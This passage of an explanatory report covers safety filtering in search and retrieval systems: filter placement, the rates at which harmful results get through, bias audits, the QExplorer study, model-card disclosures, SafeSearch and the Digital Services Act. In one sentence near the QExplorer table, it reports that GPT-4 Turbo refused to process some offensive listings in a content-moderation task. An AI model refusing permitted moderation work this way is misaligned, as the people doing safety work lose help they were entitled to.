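The operator can next filter the candidates. Whether a page contains pornography or a bank account number does not depend on the query, so the operator can score each page once, when it enters the index, and the filter only has to look up the score at search time. Other checks need both the query and the page, such as checking whether a page gives the wrong answer to a health question. If such a check takes 5 milliseconds per page, running it on 200 candidates one after another adds a second, while running it on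 the final ten adds 50 milliseconds.

Filtering after reranking is faster, but whenever the filter removes pages from the top ten, the system has to check replacements from further down the list. Filtering before reranking keeps harmful pages from using up the reranker's limited capacity. *bge-reranker-v2-m3*, the database company Pinecone's guide to a popular reranker, recommends giving the model no more than a few hundred documents. A reasonable compromise is to apply the stored page scores before reranking and the slower checks afterwards. If a filter in either position removes a good page, the searcher gets no sign that the page exists.

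Demoting a page does less damage than removing it when the filter is wrong, and it adds almost no delay if the page scores are already stored. Some rerankers also accept written instructions, so an operator could tell Qwen3-Reranker-8B to rank abusive pages lower, although the model's page, published by Alibaba's Qwen team, which built it, lists no test of such an instruction. But demotion fails when few pages match the query. If only eight pages match an unusual name, the one with the person's home address still appears on the first screen, even if it is ranked last.

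Google also demotes whole sites. According to Google's guide to its ranking systems, a "significant volume" of removals from one site becomes a signal for ranking it. Google's *Improving Search to better protect people from harassment* gives the example of sites that charge people to take down pages about them. Google changed the wording from "high" to "significant" in 2025 (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Removal-Based Demotion Systems Changes Threshold*, 2025), but neither word specifies how many removals trigger a demotion. Site-wide demotion affects harmful pages that nobody has reported, but it can also push down harmless pages on the same site.

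In a RAG system, the operator can screen the retrieved passages before they reach the language model. This is most useful when a passage contains harmful instructions or someone's private details. It does not prevent unsafe answers based on harmless passages, so the operator also has to check the answer. Waiting for the complete answer before checking it can take several seconds. Checking it in pieces as it appears is quicker, but the user may read the start of a harmful answer before the check stops it. Wrongly removed passages are harder to notice than missing search results, because the language model may fill the gap with something it learned in training.

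Logs and user reports add no delay to searches, but they help only after someone has seen a harmful page, and the viewer is often not the person harmed. A stalker who finds an address has no reason to report it, and the person who lives there may never learn that it appeared. Logs let the operator trace which version of the index or model returned a page. They also record what people searched for, so they need strict access limits and early deletion.

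### What a 90% filter lets through

Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful pages and never hides a good one. A query has 1,000 candidates, of which 2%, or 20, are harmful. The filter leaves two harmful pages among 982, so each result has a chance of about 0.2% of being harmful. If the results are independent, the chance that a list of ten contains at least one harmful page is:

1 − (1 − 2/982)¹⁰ ≈ 2%

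On a sensitive topic, half the candidates may be harmful. The same filter then leaves 50 harmful pages and 500 good ones, and the chance becomes:

1 − (1 − 50/550)¹⁰ ≈ 61%

To bring the figure for the sensitive topic back down to 2%, the filter would have to catch 99.8% of harmful pages.

An average over all searches would hide a rise in harmful results for sensitive queries. If one search in a thousand is on a sensitive topic, the share of all result lists with a harmful page rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%. Operators therefore need to measure results for sensitive queries separately.

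Harmful pages that get past a filter often come from the same site or use the same disguise, so they tend to appear together in search results rather than independently. For a given number of missed pages, fewer result lists are therefore affected, but each affected list contains more harmful pages. When a query asks for something harmful, these pages may also rank highest because they are the best matches, and the top ten will then contain more of them than the average candidate list does.

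Real filters also hide good pages. If this one hid 1% of them, it would hide 18 harmful pages and about 10 good ones from the first set of 1,000 candidates. If only one candidate in 1,000 were harmful, it would still hide about 10 good pages, but at most one harmful page. This is a good reason to use the query classifier to apply a stricter filter to sensitive topics and a looser one elsewhere.

### Auditing a system in use

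In a matched-pair audit, the auditor sends two queries that differ in one respect, such as dialect or the gender of the person they mention, and compares the results. Both queries should go out at the same time, from the same place and without a search history, because differences in time, place or history can change the results. Sending one query twice shows how much the results vary at random.

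For example, an auditor might send 200 pairs of queries, each with one query about a woman and one about a man, and count the result lists that contain a hostile page. In 170 pairs, both lists contain one or neither does. In the other 30, a hostile page appears only for the query about a woman in 22 pairs and only for the query about a man in 8. If gender made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time, so the auditor would have fairly good evidence of a disparity.

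The index could still be the cause. To test whether the ranker has learned a preference, the auditor would need access to the ranker and a controlled test set such as Grep-BiasIR.

Operators can also keep a fixed set of sensitive queries and rerun it after every change to the model, filter or index. The set has to be large, because even if 300 randomly chosen sensitive queries return no harmful page, as many as 1% of all such queries could still return one (at 95% confidence). A fixed set also goes out of date as new scams and slang appear, and engineers who know the queries may tune the system to pass them. Adding new queries and hiding some from the engineers would reduce both problems.

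### Searching for more of what users report

One report can lead to many similar pages if the operator turns it into a good search query. Ren, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe in *QExplorer* how they did this at Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, where prohibited listings include counterfeit diplomas and disguised offers of paid companionship. Previously, when a user reported a listing that the filters had missed, a human auditor marked the suspicious phrase and searched for it. Some phrases were so long that they might match no other listing, and others, such as "companionship", matched too many harmless ones.

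The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen1.5-7B-Chat on 25,772 reported listings and the phrases auditors had marked. They then trained it on about 600 examples of better and worse sets of search terms, counting a term as better if more than 5% of the listings it returned were prohibited.

The offline test used 402 listings from one day in October 2024. Ren and colleagues ran every query before the auditors began removing listings, so that each method searched nearly the same collection.

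| Source of queries | Queries | Queries that found a prohibited listing | Prohibited listings in the top 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human auditors | 321 | 157 (48.9%) | 725 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 247 | 130 (52.6%) | 1,082 |
| Fine-tuned model | 296 | 166 (56.1%) | 1,321 |

The difference in success rate between the model and the auditors is small enough to be due to chance. The model's main advantage was that each of its successful queries found about eight prohibited listings, compared with fewer than five for the auditors. GPT-4 Turbo produced fewer queries partly because it refused to process some of the offensive listings.

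Over 20 weeks of live use, the model's queries led auditors to 59.9% more prohibited listings. The live test did not compare equal numbers of searches, so some of the gain may come from searching more. On the other hand, about 20% of the model's suggestions matched an auditor's query, and Ren and colleagues credited those to the auditor.

This method should also work for finding abuse or leaked personal data in other indexes, but Xianyu is not a web search engine, and nobody knows how many prohibited listings remained. The method also depends on reports, so the model has no starting examples for a type of harmful page that nobody recognises or reports. Ren and colleagues found that the second stage of training made the model's queries less varied, which could make unfamiliar kinds of listing harder to find.

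### What model cards disclose

Developers publish a model card with a model to describe its training, performance and limits. The cards for four current retrieval models differ widely in the information they include.

| Model | Data filtering | Bias | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Embed-8B (NVIDIA) | No filter described | No measurement or mitigation | "None Known" |
| EmbeddingGemma (Google DeepMind) | Child sexual abuse material, some personal data, quality and safety | General warning, no measurement | Filters removed "certain" kinds |
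| Qwen3-Reranker-8B (Qwen) | No information | No information | No information |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 (BAAI) | No information | No information | No information |

The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Embed-8B-BF16* (2026) is the most detailed. It names the public training datasets, which include Reddit posts and news articles, and the language models that generated synthetic data. Its "None Known" entry for personal data is hard to accept, because news articles routinely identify people. NVIDIA also reports training on data from user interactions, which can include prompts. The card rules out correcting or removing data from external sources on request.

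NVIDIA also enters "None" for personal data that someone could generate or reverse-engineer. That may describe the training data fairly, but a reader could take it to mean that the model's vectors are safe to expose. Inversion attacks have succeeded against other embedding models, so an operator should still protect the stored vectors.

Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card* describes filtering about 320 billion tokens of training text, but does not give the amount removed or the error rate. It warns that gaps and biases in the data can affect the model and encourages developers to monitor for bias. The model's intended uses include search, classification and fact-checking, and a separate policy lists prohibited uses.

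The two reranker cards mostly contain benchmark scores and code. *bge-reranker-v2-m3*, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), was downloaded 18.7 million times in one month of 2026. Its card gives no limits on use beyond advice to choose a model that suits the task. Qwen's card for its embedding model also doesn't discuss data or bias.

To predict how one of these models will behave, a deployer most needs to know how often abusive or stereotyped passages appeared among the training positives and among the negatives, since a difference between the two rates can teach the model a preference. None of the four model cards reports these rates, or results for male and female versions of the same document, for queries in different dialects, or for harmful requests.

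Anyone who downloads the models can fill part of this gap with public tests such as Grep-BiasIR and AdvBench-IR, which are small enough to run quickly. But a deployer cannot reconstruct the training labels from the weights, or tell from dataset names alone which examples the developer kept or how it chose the negatives.

### Google's safe-search and removal rules

Google's SafeSearch filter has three settings, according to its help page. "Filter" blocks all explicit results and is the default for people Google's systems identify as possibly under 18. "Blur", the default for everyone else, blurs explicit images but can still show relevant explicit text and links. "Off" removes both restrictions. The page lists nudity, other explicit content, violence and gore, but not hate speech or false medical advice, so parents should not rely on SafeSearch to block those.

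Google acknowledges that no filter is completely accurate and says it does not design SafeSearch to remove explicit material of significant artistic, educational or historical value. Google's *SafeSearch and your website* warns that if a site mixes explicit and ordinary pages, the filter may hide the entire site, including the ordinary pages. Search Engine Land's summary of Google's 2022 guidance, *Google merges its SafeSearch help information into a single new document*, adds that medical nudity can still count as explicit and that Google may take two to three months to process adult pages properly. A clinic that reorganises its site to fix an error could therefore stay hidden for weeks.

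Google relies heavily on requests to find and remove personal data from its search results. People can ask it to remove some personal information or submit a legal request, and there is a separate process for images of people under 18. These rules go further than the EU right to delist results for a person's name, but the person affected usually has to find the page first. Google points out that the page may stay on the web after it disappears from the results.

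### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act sets extra duties for search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Google Search and Bing have been in this category since 2023. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot to come under the Act, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks from its service and algorithms (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

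Article 34 of the Act requires these risk assessments at least once a year. They must cover illegal content and effects on privacy, discrimination, public health and children, so they can include lawful but harmful pages. The company must consider how its algorithms and its use of data contribute to each risk. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks compliance every year. The company must later publish the audit report and its risk assessment, though it may remove confidential information. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study these risks.

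These duties could produce the evidence about live systems that model cards lack. But the Act does not require a particular test, such as matched pairs, or set a maximum rate of harmful results. A company can therefore describe its filters in detail without reporting how often they fail on sensitive queries. It is also unclear how the rules will work for ChatGPT, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the answers to emerge only as the Commission supervises the service.

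A hospital or small company that runs a downloaded reranker over its own files has far fewer than 45 million users, so the extra duties do not apply to it. Other laws still protect the personal data in those files, but the operator can find out what the reranker has learned only from the model card and its own tests.
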